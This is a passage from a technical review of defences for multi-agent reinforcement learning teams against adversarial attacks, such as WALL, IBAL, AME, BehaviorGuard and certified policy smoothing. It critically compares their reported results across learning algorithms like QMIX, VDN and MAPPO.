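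ROMANCE is presented as working with any value decomposition method, and its design supports this, because all these methods give each agent a value for every action. The evidence outside QMIX is thin, since VDN and QPLEX were tested only on 2s3z, where ROMANCE clearly improved both. For MAPPO, a designer would need another way to choose the harmful action, such as the least likely one, which Li and colleagues used in their attacks.

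### WALL attacks the helpers too

ROMANCE's attacks leave the victim's teammates free to help it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a team trained this way learns to rely on its helpers, and that an attacker can exploit this reliance by attacking the helpers next. The paper's Wolfpack attack does this, and WALL trains a team against it.

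The attack first forces one randomly chosen agent to take the action that lowers the team's value Q_tot the most. To predict which teammates will help, the attacker calculates how the drop in Q_tot would change each teammate's action values if the team learned from it, and converts the old and new values into probabilities to compare them. It then spends three steps interfering with the actions of the teammates whose probabilities change the most. On 8m, a battle between two teams of eight Marines, it attacks one Marine and then three others.

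Another network helps the attacker choose when to start by learning to predict the next states of the battle. The attacker uses these predictions to estimate how much Q_tot would fall if the attack began at each of the next 20 steps. The attack is more likely to start when the expected fall is large.

All of this relies on Q_tot and its connection to the individual agents' values, which QMIX, VDN and QPLEX provide. The learning rule stays the same. A version for MAPPO would need another way to choose the harmful actions and the likely helpers.

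### Six defences on QMIX, VDN and QPLEX

Lee, Hwang and colleagues also provide the most useful comparison of defences across algorithms. They tested WALL, ROMANCE, RAP, ERNIE and two simpler methods, RARL and RANDOM, with QMIX, VDN and QPLEX on the same six StarCraft maps. RARL trains the team against a single learned attacker, and RANDOM trains it with random interference.

Undefended QPLEX teams won 98.4% of their games without an attack, 57.2% under EGA attacks and 33.1% under Wolfpack attacks. The corresponding figures were 98.7%, 69.6% and 39.4% for QMIX, and 95.6%, 73.8% and 44.1% for VDN. Under both attacks, the win rate fell least for VDN and most for QPLEX. But the attackers used values learned with the same algorithm as the team, so the three algorithms may not have faced equally strong attacks.

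This problem matters less when comparing defences within one algorithm. The table shows how many percentage points each defence added to the undefended team's average win rate.

| | QMIX, EGA | VDN, EGA | QPLEX, EGA | QMIX, Wolfpack | VDN, Wolfpack | QPLEX, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL | +24 | +20 | +36 | +54 | +47 | +59 |
| ROMANCE | +18 | +17 | +29 | +20 | +14 | +24 |
| RAP | +12 | +15 | +30 | +19 | +21 | +28 |
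| RANDOM | +7 | +4 | +20 | +24 | +17 | +20 |
| RARL | +8 | +4 | +20 | +13 | +5 | +18 |
| ERNIE | +6 | +3 | +17 | +11 | −1 | +20 |

These gains come from the individual map results, because some published averages for QPLEX don't match them. For ROMANCE under Wolfpack attacks, the published average is 50.8%, but the six map results average 57.3%. With the published figure, ROMANCE would rank last of the six defences on QPLEX instead of third.

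WALL comes first in every column. Under Wolfpack attacks, it also had the highest win rate in all 18 combinations of map and algorithm, partly because WALL teams trained against that attack. However, WALL also had the highest average against EGA, the attack that ROMANCE trains against, and against random interference, which RANDOM trains against. Someone choosing among these six defences would therefore pick WALL whichever of the three algorithms the team used.

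The sizes of the gains vary more than the ranking. Almost every defence helped QPLEX the most, but QPLEX also had the most room to improve. Under Wolfpack attacks, WALL prevented 89% of the defeats that undefended teams suffered with QMIX, 84% with VDN and 89% with QPLEX, so by this measure it worked about equally well on all three. ERNIE was less consistent, preventing 18% of QMIX's defeats, 30% of QPLEX's and none of VDN's. Its penalty concerns observations, while both attacks in this test change actions, so the test doesn't show what ERNIE does best.

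### Reversals below first place

The order of the six defences hardly changes between algorithms under EGA attacks, but it changes more under Wolfpack attacks. Under Wolfpack, RANDOM is 5 points ahead of RAP on QMIX, but RAP is ahead by 4 on VDN and 8 on QPLEX.

RAP's lead on QPLEX is large compared with the variation between runs, but RANDOM's lead on QMIX is not. The standard deviation of RANDOM's results across the five QMIX runs was 27 points on 2s3z and 31 on 3m. If the variation on each map is independent, RANDOM's 5-point lead has a standard error of about 6 points. For RAP on VDN, the reported standard deviation on 3m without an attack is 48.4 points, which is impossible with a mean of 96.8% because no win rate can exceed 100%.

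Single maps show clearer reversals. These are the win rates on 3m under Wolfpack attacks:

| | QMIX | VDN | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 21% | 12% |
| RANDOM | 57% | 89% | 17% |
| ERNIE | 35% | 26% | 49% |
| WALL | 91% | 92% | 88% |

On the map 3m, training with random interference (RANDOM) worked almost as well as WALL for VDN but barely helped QPLEX. ERNIE did little for VDN but beat RANDOM by 32 points on QPLEX. The standard deviations for RANDOM and ERNIE on these two algorithms are between 1 and 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the results, even though 3m is the most striking of the six maps. Averages over several maps can therefore hide cases in which the better of two defences depends on the algorithm.

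The cause of this reversal is unclear. The three agents on 3m have the same abilities, so the way an algorithm divides the reward among them might matter less than on maps with mixed units. It would be worth repeating the test with new runs before trying to explain the result.

### What the comparison holds constant

The comparison is well controlled in some respects. In the published settings, the agents have the same network size, memory size, learning rate and exploration schedule with all three algorithms. The algorithms differ in how they combine the agents' values, so the comparison should show whether a defence depends strongly on the mixing network.

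The same controls make it a narrow test of generality. All the agents choose the highest-scoring action, learn from stored experience and stop exploring after training. The test therefore excludes the main differences that might make a defence depend on the algorithm, such as different types of output. WALL's success on three algorithms is good evidence that it works throughout the value decomposition family, but little evidence that it would work on MAPPO.

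Tuning was also uneven, because Lee, Hwang and colleagues tuned WALL's settings, including the number and length of the attacks, but ran the other methods with their designers' settings. ROMANCE's settings came from work done mainly on QMIX. ERNIE's designers had worked on traffic and robots, so their settings may suit StarCraft poorly. This could explain some of WALL's lead. However, better settings would have to add 26 points to the second-best average win rate on VDN and 31 points on QPLEX to close the gap under Wolfpack attacks. Tuning alone seems unlikely to make that much difference, but it could easily change the order of the other defences.

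WALL's settings stayed the same across the three algorithms, which counts against the claim that a defence has to be retuned for each algorithm, at least within one family. The settings did vary between maps. For instance, the number of helpers attacked during training was one on the map 3m and four on MMM, which has ten units per side. Team size seems to have mattered more for tuning WALL than the learning algorithm did.

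### Breaking the links between agents

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBAL, which trains a team while an attacker disrupts the agents' ability to coordinate. IBAL does not use the learner's values.

At the start of each training episode, IBAL divides the team at random into two groups. It then uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, to find the links between them. For two quantities X and Y, given what is already known, Z, it is

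I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

where H measures uncertainty. If learning Y leaves the uncertainty about X unchanged, the mutual information is zero.

The attack has two parts. The first calculates which numbers in an agent's observation depend most on what the other group does, and sets them to zero. In StarCraft, these are mostly the numbers describing the other group's units, so the two groups can no longer see each other. The second part sometimes replaces an agent's action with the one that reveals least about the other group's actions. Marines attacked in this way tend to retreat instead of fighting beside their teammates. IBAL makes these replacements more often as the team improves.

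Lee, Kang and colleagues estimate the mutual information with separate networks trained on recorded play. These networks need the agents' observations and actions, but not their action values. The case for generality is therefore stronger than for ROMANCE or WALL, since MAPPO provides everything the attacker needs.

The main experiments use QMIX. The table shows average win rates over six conditions: no attack, random interference, altered observations, EGA, Wolfpack and IBAL's own attack.

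| | 3m | 3s against 3z | 2s3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| ERNIE | 52% | 75% | 62% |
| ROMANCE | 58% | 83% | 70% |
| WALL | 64% | 84% | 79% |
| IBAL | 81% | 95% | 89% |

Most of IBAL's lead over WALL comes from the tests under IBAL's own attack, where IBAL teams won 78%, 92% and 79% of their games on the three maps and WALL teams won 0%, 26% and 14%. Without those tests, IBAL is about 4 points ahead of WALL on 3m, and the two are within a point of each other on the other maps. The four defences rank in the same order on all three maps, with ERNIE last, as it was on QMIX in the tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues. The two studies come from the same research group and share several methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

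Lee, Kang and colleagues also tried IBAL with MAPPO and report that it made those teams more robust too. This is direct evidence that a defence based on attacks during training can work with an actor-critic algorithm as well as with value decomposition. They tuned only the settings that IBAL adds, such as the largest group to attack and how many numbers to hide, so comparisons with other defences have the same weakness as those for WALL.

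### A random adversary

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (2025) presents another method of this kind, ATSA, which deals with altered observations. Like PA-AD, it uses a director to guide the alterations. In ATSA, the director earns reward both for harming the team and for keeping its choices random, so the team faces a wider range of attacks and is less likely to adapt to just one.

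The abstract reports better results than earlier methods in StarCraft and simulated driving, but doesn't name the learning algorithms used. Results from two environments don't show that a defence works with several algorithms unless the algorithm is changed while the environment stays the same. The abstract also mentions a proof that the director converges to the best possible attack. This proof concerns how the attacker learns and doesn't show that the defence works for every algorithm the team might use.

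### The missing comparison across families

ERNIE and IBAL have each helped teams trained with algorithms from both families, so neither is limited to the type of algorithm on which it was first tested. Testing whether the two families need different defences would require running at least two defences on both, in the same environment and with equal tuning. Neither study does this. Bukharin and colleagues compare their two versions of ERNIE on QCOMBO and COMA without reporting equal tuning, and Lee, Kang and colleagues tuned their own method more than its rivals.

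A small experiment would be enough. It could train teams on a few StarCraft maps with QMIX and MAPPO, using each algorithm with no defence, with ERNIE and with IBAL. Both defences are known to work with an actor-critic algorithm, so little would need redesigning. If each of the six combinations had the same number of tuning trials, followed by ten new runs, the results could show a reversal like the one on the traffic grids or suggest that one is much less likely.

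## Does a defence outside the learning algorithm avoid the problem?

Some defences leave the learning rule alone and act on a trained policy's inputs or outputs, by comparing messages, repairing them, or overriding suspicious actions. Many of these defences contain a part that someone has to train or calibrate on a particular team, and some work only if the policy has already learned to act under unusual conditions. They may therefore not work with every learning algorithm, even though the steps themselves seem to need neither a mixer nor a critic.

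### Taking a vote among messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a method that protects an agent that relies on messages from its teammates. The attacker can replace these messages with anything, as long as it changes fewer than half of them, and the agent doesn't know which ones are false.

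AME runs the agent's policy many times, each time on a different small group of messages. It then takes the most common action if the actions are discrete, or the median if they are continuous.

Suppose there are nine agents, so each receives eight messages, and AME uses groups of two. Eight messages form 28 pairs:

| Corrupted messages | Clean pairs | Pairs with a corrupted message |
|---|---|---|
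| 1 | 21 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |

With up to two corrupted messages, most pairs are clean, so for continuous actions the median stays within the range that the clean pairs suggest. For example, if two messages are corrupted and the 15 clean pairs all suggest a speed between 40 and 50, the median also lies in that range, whatever the other 13 pairs suggest. With three corrupted messages, this guarantee no longer holds.

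Discrete actions need a further condition because the clean pairs may disagree. If eight clean pairs vote to go left and seven vote to go right, 13 corrupted pairs that all vote to wait will decide the action. The guarantee therefore applies only when the winning action has more than 13 votes, since at least one of those votes must then come from a clean pair.

AME tolerates more false messages when each vote uses a smaller group of messages. With one message per vote, three false messages still leave five of the eight votes uncorrupted, but each vote is based on less information.

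The counting doesn't depend on how the policy learned. But AME guarantees only that the agent takes an action its policy might have chosen from some pair of clean messages or, for continuous actions, an action between such choices. This guarantee helps little if the policy can't do its job with only two messages. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a random pair of messages at every step. This training needs no attacker and works with any learning algorithm, but a team that had learned to use all eight messages would have to train again.

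In the main experiments, the agents learned with PPO and shared one network. In one task, nine agents looked for food of their own colour and told each other about food they had seen. In another, ten distributors shared reports of customer demand. The strongest attacker learned which false messages would most reduce one victim's reward. With one or two corrupted messages, the AME agent earned about as much reward as it did without an attack, and with three it still did better than the alternatives. The undefended agent sometimes did worse than one that received no messages.

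In these tests, adversarial training against two learned attackers made agents no more robust than undefended ones. Sun and colleagues suggest three reasons, all of which concern the attack rather than PPO: there were too many agents, the victim couldn't tell which messages were false, and the changes were too large to adapt to.

AME again made the agents much more robust when combined with QMIX in the food task. This is good evidence that AME can protect teams from both families. However, the only comparison was with undefended QMIX, so it is unknown whether adversarial training would have failed there too.

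### Discounting messages instead of counting them

A vote can also discard useful information. If only one of the eight teammates has seen the agent's food, its message appears in seven of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote it. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* makes this objection to AME and argues that an agent should use what it already knows to judge each message. For example, an agent that has searched a location and found nothing has good reason to doubt a message that the target is there.

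The paper's method, ADMAC, gives every action a preference score based on the agent's own observations. Each message then raises or lowers these scores by an amount that is multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent prefers searching on the left by 1 point, and a false message favours the right by 3. At full weight, the message reduces the probability that the agent searches on the left to 12%. With a weight of 0.1, the probability is 67%.

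A separate network estimates the weights. To train it, the researchers first train the policy without attacks, then replace about two thirds of the messages with random or deliberately harmful ones. They label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would have chosen without interference, so some altered messages count as reliable and some genuine ones do not.

ADMAC needs a policy network that keeps the contribution of each message separate. Most networks mix the messages together, so a designer can't simply add ADMAC to a finished team. The paper describes ADMAC as compatible with many training algorithms, but tests it only with a version of REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards.

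In three tasks with five agents each, ADMAC had the best overall results. AME gave some protection but did badly without an attack. Adversarial training had not helped in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, but here it helped against strong attacks, though it slightly reduced ordinary performance.

These differences cannot be attributed to the change from PPO to REINFORCE, because the tasks, attacks and team size also changed. Team size matters a lot for AME. In a team of five, each agent receives four messages, which form six pairs. One corrupted message leaves only three of those pairs clean, which is half and not a majority, so AME would have to decide from single messages to keep a clean majority. Its poor results may therefore be due to the small teams rather than the learning algorithm.

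### A filter for each team

A filter can instead be designed to repair false messages before they reach the policy. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, built one from a detector that picks out suspicious messages and a reconstructor that estimates what they originally contained. They tested it on CommNet, TarMAC and NDQ, three methods for learning to communicate.

In each case, they trained the team, then an attacker that controlled one agent's messages, and finally the filter. On CommNet, the attack reduced the team's reward by 40% in one predator-prey task and 33% in another, and the filter restored most of the loss. On TarMAC, which controlled cars at a junction, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and recovered to 96.4% with the filter. In a harder version with more junctions, it fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and rose to 93.2%, but the confidence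 intervals of about 7 and 8 points are too wide to show that the filter helped. On NDQ, the filter brought the win rate back to about 60% on one StarCraft map and 55% on another.

The same design worked with three quite different methods, though Xue and colleagues tested each in a different environment. They also trained a new filter for each one, using labels that showed which messages the attacker had altered.

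This is probably unavoidable when agents learn their own messages, because the numbers in a message mean whatever the team came to use them for. Two CommNet teams trained from different seeds could use different codes, and a filter trained on one might be useless for the other. The filter would then have to fit the individual team, which is stricter than fitting its learning algorithm but requires only more training and no new design.

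A fixed filter is also vulnerable to an attacker retrained against it. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker, teams in the two CommNet tasks lost about 30% and 20% of their reward. Training a set of filters and attackers against each other raised the expected reward by about 2% in one task and 11% in the other, compared with a single filter.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, present Herald, a module for teams that have already finished training. Herald learns how teammates' messages usually change over time, and uses this to predict lost messages and reject received ones that don't fit. It doesn't change the agents' policies. In StarCraft, teams with Herald kept 92.1% of their normal win rate when 90% of messages were lost, and withstood several kinds of false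 message.

Herald still has to learn from the team it will protect, because how messages change depends on the team's policy as well as on the environment. It first trains on recordings of the team working normally, with message losses and false messages added afterwards. It then trains while active during the team's play, so it also learns from the situations its own mistakes create. Hu and colleagues designed it for agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it, which neither QMIX nor MAPPO does.

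### Watching for hidden triggers

Other defences monitor what the policy does rather than its inputs. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach against backdoors such as MARNet, in which a team behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears.

BehaviorGuard first records how likely the agent is to choose each action in clean runs. While the agent is working, it calculates a drift score at every step:

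drift = ½ Σ_k ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

Here p_k is the current probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose an agent normally attacks with probability 0.7 and retreats with probability 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If these probabilities change to 0.4 and 0.6, both are three standard deviations from their means, and the drift is 9.

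A score counts as suspicious if it exceeds 95% of the scores from clean runs. After five suspicious steps in a row, BehaviorGuard begins to intervene. At each step it has a 50% chance of replacing the agent's action with the one that was most common at that point in clean runs.

The table gives win rates for the multi-agent tasks and game scores for the four single-agent Atari games. "Clean" means no trigger and no defence.

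| Task | Clean | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team, QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| Cooperative team, COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass (competitive) | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo (competitive) | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (competitive) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
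| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The recovery is almost complete for both QMIX and COMA, although QMIX is value-based and COMA is actor-critic. The method needs action probabilities, so using it with QMIX requires converting QMIX's values first.

Yu, Yin and colleagues did have to adapt BehaviorGuard to the type of task. In single-agent games, a backdoor makes the drift scores more spread out, but in competitive games it can make them less so. They therefore added a measure of how abruptly the scores change. Without it, the recovered win rates in the three competitive tasks fell from 50%, 37% and 51% to 34%, 26% and 36%. The correction also depends on the task, since BehaviorGuard can override the whole team's actions in a cooperative task but corrects only the victim's in a competitive one. These adaptations depend on how the agents interact rather than on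 which algorithm trained them.

The competitive results are harder to interpret than the others because Yu, Yin and colleagues describe those tasks as having continuous actions but also list continuous-action policies as future work.

The same experiments compare several defences on both cooperative teams. STRIP looks for abnormal responses to suspicious inputs, while BIRD and SHINE try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. These are the win rates when the trigger is present:

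| Defence | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary retraining | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| STRIP | 85.3% | 71.3% |
| BIRD | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| SHINE | 98.6% | 88.1% |
| BehaviorGuard | 96.9% | 94.2% |

SHINE ranks first on QMIX but third on COMA. Its lead over BehaviorGuard on QMIX is only 1.7 points, about as large as the reported variation in each result. BehaviorGuard leads by 6.1 points on COMA, so using it for both teams would sacrifice little performance. The ranking changes more clearly among the weaker defences, where STRIP is 2.7 points better than ordinary retraining on QMIX but 11 points worse on COMA. As in the comparison of WALL with its rivals, the learning algorithm seems to affect the order of the weaker defences more than the choice of a good one.

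This evidence covers only one kind of backdoor, and it is unclear whether the QMIX and COMA teams played the same task or whether each defence received equal tuning. BehaviorGuard also needs runs known to be clean, and new ones whenever the policy or its opponents change. Yu, Yin and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker that deliberately keeps the drift low.

### Smoothing a finished policy

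The broadest claim to generality is for randomised smoothing, which *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents as a procedure that can make any reinforcement learning agent provably robust. The method adds random noise to the policy's input. In one common version, the agent runs its policy on many noisy copies of an observation and takes the action that comes up most often. If that action comes up much more often than any other, a small change to the observation can't change which action the agent takes.

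Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to trained QMIX and VDN teams. For each agent, they calculate a certified radius, the size of alteration below which the winning action is guaranteed to stay the same:

d = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower estimate of how often the winning action comes up, and p_B is an upper estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the observation. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.13.

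A team is harder to certify than a single agent. The team's radius is that of its least robust member, and the risk of error accumulates across agents and time steps. If each certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of four is wrong can reach 20% in a single time step. Mu and colleagues reduce the problem with a statistical correction that accounts for each agent's importance to the team's reward. Agents that fail the test are left out of the certificate, so it may not cover the whole team.

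They report meaningful guarantees for both algorithms in two environments, with teams of two and four agents. But they use the team's learned action values to judge how much an agent matters. MAPPO normally has no such values, so a designer would have to replace this part of the method for MAPPO. The vote counting could stay, because it requires only a policy that outputs actions.

### Stable actions that lead nowhere

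A certificate shows that an action won't change, but the action may still be a bad one. A robot that always stood still would have the largest possible radius but would never reach its goal. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, shows how much this can matter. Four agents share a small grid with obstacles. Each sees only a five-by-five-cell window and has 64 steps to reach its own goal. Success is the share of agents that arrive in time.

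Ahmed compared ordinary PPO with two policies trained for robustness and with a "student" trained afterwards. The first robust policy combined adversarial training with adversarial regularisation. The second continued this training with an added term that rewards a large certified radius. The student learned from situations that a finished robust policy had visited and was trained to maximise that radius.

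| Policy | Success without attack | Success in the worst of 21 attack settings | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Robust training | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Robust training with the radius term | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Student trained afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The student had the largest certified radius and the worst results. Ahmed's explanation is that it acts slightly differently from the policy it learned from, so it reaches situations missing from its training data, where it acts even worse. Even if the student chose a different action at only one step in 50, it would leave the original route at least once in 64 steps about 73% of the time. Training on the agent's own current behaviour avoids this problem, which is why the same radius term did no harm in the second robust policy. The second stage of Herald's training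 serves the same purpose.

The student is a retrained policy, so its failure doesn't directly show what happens when someone adds smoothing to a finished policy. Ahmed also added smoothing to finished policies, and success without an attack fell to about 65% for every policy, including the two robust ones. A likely reason is that the observations in this task are all zeros and ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns these into values such as 0.93 and −0.08, which an ordinary policy has never seen. One wrong step can then block a teammate or put the agent in an unfamiliar position.

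This can't be the whole explanation, because the second robust policy had also trained to keep the same action under this kind of noise. That objective had only a small weight in training, because a larger weight made the policy stop exploring. A policy may work well with smoothing only if it acts under smoothing throughout training.

The certified radius was also too small to cover the attacks. An attack that changes each of the 75 numbers in an observation by 0.2 can have a total size of 1.73, more than eight times the student's radius.

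The improvement from 2.5% to 77.5% probably overstates the benefit of robust training, because much of it comes from the unusually strong effect of one simple attack. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to FGSM, which takes a single step. An attack that takes ten smaller steps within the same limit should normally do at least as much damage. But even with five attempts per episode, the ten-step attack left ordinary PPO with 72.5% success at a limit of 0.2 and 42.5% at 0.3. At 0.3, the second robust policy achieved 75.8%, an improvement of 33 points rather than 75.

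Ahmed tested only PPO, on one size of grid with four agents, so the experiments can't show whether smoothing would harm a QMIX team's performance as much. The paper suggests that its training method would also work in StarCraft and the particle environments because the method isn't specific to finding paths, but this reasoning doesn't extend to other learning algorithms. The regularisation penalties compare action probabilities, whereas QMIX estimates action values, so it would need a formula like the one Zhang and colleagues wrote for DQN.

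## Does a defence still work in another environment or against another attack?

Once a team is in use, an attacker can switch attacks, or the operator can give the team a new task, while the learning algorithm stays the same. If such changes ruin a defence more often than a change of algorithm does, matching the defence to the algorithm is not the most urgent problem. There is some reason to suspect this, because Li and colleagues found no strong link between how well a team withstands one type of disturbance and how well it withstands another.

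### Altering observations and actions together

PA-AD and ATLA train a team against altered observations, while M3DDPG prepares each agent for slightly harmful actions by the others. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) tested all three against an attacker that alters observations and actions at the same time. The attacker could change each number in an observation by up to 0.02 and each number in an action by up to 0.05.

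The table shows average rewards for three pursuers trained with MADDPG in predator-prey, with all three under attack.

| Defence | No attack | Observations only | Actions only | Both | Loss under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134.6 | 131.8 | 129.7 | 127.3 | 5.4% |
| PA-AD | 140.4 | 135.7 | 133.1 | 130.7 | 6.9% |
| ATLA | 122.3 | 119.8 | 115.0 | 113.8 | 7.0% |
| M3DDPG | 136.3 | 136.5 | 129.5 | 127.4 | 6.6% |

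None of the defences reduced the loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that a well-defended team may even be more vulnerable, because its better-trained networks give the attacker more accurate gradients. The differences are too small to support this. The PA-AD team's loss was only 2.3 larger than the undefended team's, and the difference between two losses has a standard error of about 2.8, since each average comes from 2,500 episodes with a standard deviation of about 70.

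The results also don't show that combining the attacks defeated the defences. PA-AD trains against altered observations, but when the attacker altered only observations, the PA-AD team lost 3.3% and the undefended team lost 2.1%, so the defence had no visible benefit even against that attack alone. M3DDPG may have trained against very small changes, since this version shifted the actions by only 0.001 times the critic's gradient. A stronger attack would have been a better test.

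Teams of six pursuers learned with FACMAC, which trains actors as MADDPG does but uses a mixing network like QMIX's to combine the agents' critics. With three of the six under attack, the undefended team and the PA-AD team each lost 4.8%, and the ATLA team lost 3.2%. Because the number of agents changed along with the algorithm, it's impossible to tell from these figures whether either defence works better with FACMAC than with MADDPG.

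### Retraining moves the weakness

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of attacker, which controls the opposing side in a competitive game and can't alter the team's observations or actions. It learns by trial and error how to exploit a team whose policies are fixed. In predator-prey, where the attacker controls the prey, the attack reduced the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of normal, depending on what limited the attacker's view of the game.

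Such an attack is specific to its victim. In one setting, it lowered the catch rate of MADDPG predators from 90% of games to 58%. Against predators that followed simple hand-written rules, prey using the same attack did worse than ordinary prey, and the catch rate rose from 26% to 31%.

The attack still worked after five rounds of retraining the predators against it. Rock, paper, scissors shows why. A player who always chooses rock loses to paper. Retraining against paper produces a player who always chooses scissors, who loses to rock. The only safe policy is to choose all three with equal probability. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing their own policy alone. Ma and colleagues point out that no theory shows that retraining brings a team closer to an equilibrium, and finding one in a large game is believed to be computationally infeasible.

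They then tried a policy ensemble, in which the defender repeatedly switches between several prepared policies. When the attacker could train against all of them, the attack's effectiveness changed by less than 0.3% in every setting. When it could train against only a third of them, effectiveness fell by 13% on average over 30 settings, where a 100% fall would mean that the attack failed completely. The results ranged from a 43% fall to a 10% rise.

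The 0.3% figure is suspiciously small, because chance alone should produce larger differences over 1,000 test games. If the published numbers are fractions rather than percentages, the average reduction with full access would be about 5%, which is still modest.

Continued fine-tuning, which keeps adjusting the policy during use, needs fewer resources than an ensemble but helped little, probably because the adjusted policy stayed close to the old one. Ma and colleagues recommend regularly replacing the policies in the ensemble and making them more diverse. Neither defence depends on which algorithm trained the policies. An ensemble could combine teams trained with different algorithms, since those teams might have different weaknesses. However, the defence tests used only MADDPG.

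### A guarantee for two players

PATROL is designed to bring a policy closer to an equilibrium during training. Its theory covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. With three or more parties, this guarantee no longer holds, because an equilibrium policy is only the best reply to what the others currently do. If one of them changes its behaviour, the result can fall below the equilibrium level.

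Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PATROL against neutral attackers, which belong to neither side and take no part in the battle but learn to move in ways that make the victim fail. On the StarCraft map 1m, the victim is one Marine fighting a computer-controlled Marine, with neutral Marines nearby.

| Defence on 1m | Wins without attack | Wins under attack |
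|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4% |
| CAMP | 100% | 6% |
| PATROL | 98% | 82% |
| PATROL, after the attackers changed | 98% | 38% |

CAMP trains a policy to have a large certified radius against altered observations. Neutral agents don't alter observations, so its failure here is unsurprising. In a driving task at a junction, agents with CAMP succeeded 44% of the time under attack, compared with 28% for undefended agents. But they also succeeded 10 percentage points more often without an attack, so part of this gain came from a generally better policy.

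PATROL worked well against a single known attacker. The map in that test already contained three parties, but one of them, the computer's Marine, follows fixed rules and can count as part of the environment. When Peng and colleagues increased the number of attackers and retrained them, the win rate fell by 44 points to 38%. They attribute the fall to PATROL's assumptions, but the test changed two things at once. Retraining a single attacker against PATROL would show how much of the fall came from the larger number of parties.

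Ordinary retraining had a different drawback, which was a lower win rate without an attack. After a team retrained against three neutral attackers, that rate fell from 95% to 35%, while its win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%. (The study's text and table name different maps for this test.) At these rates, retraining raises the overall win rate only if attackers appear in more than about 43% of battles. The QMIX teams that trained against PA-AD in earlier tests still won every game without an attack, so retraining does not always cause such a large drop.

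### Preparing for an attacker with unknown aims

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, try to defend against many attacks at once. The agents in a team don't know whether one of them is hostile, which one it is, or what its goal is. Like EIR-MAPPO, Kazari and Dán treat this as a Bayesian game, but EIR-MAPPO prepares only for an attacker that does as much harm as it can. They instead give each agent a type between 0 and 1. An agent of type 0 tries to help the team succeed, and one of type 1 tries to minimise the team's reward. The values in between represent all other aims, such as doing some harm while behaving normally enough to escape notice.

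Nobody can train a team against infinitely many types. The method, BATPAL, therefore groups attackers by severity:

severity = (V_max − V_attack) / (V_max − V_min)

V_max is the expected reward of an undefended reference team without an attack. V_attack is the team's expected reward when an attacker controls one member, and V_min is the lowest reward such an attacker can force on it. On 2s3z, V_max is 15.3 and V_min is 4. An attacker that reduces the reference team's reward to 9 has a severity of 0.56, which puts it in the third of four equal levels.

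For each level, BATPAL trains an attacker to do as much harm as possible to the team in training, while keeping its severity against the reference team within that level. The reference team never changes, so the levels keep their meaning as the defended team improves. Mild and severe attackers have to behave differently, so the team meets more varied opponents than it would if every attacker maximised harm. As in EIR-MAPPO, the policy receives an estimate of which agent is hostile, but BATPAL's estimate also covers the severity of the attack.

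Kazari and Dán judge a policy by its regret, the difference between its reward and that of the best response to the same attacker. They prove that the best worst-case policy for level k out of K has a regret of at most

(k/K) × (V_max − V_min)

against any attacker in that level. For the mildest of four levels on 2s3z, the limit is about 2.8. For the most severe it is 11.3, which the undefended reference team already meets. The proof also assumes that the agents see the full state, and it concerns a separate policy for each level, whereas BATPAL trains a single policy that has to work out the level for itself.

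### One algorithm, four environments

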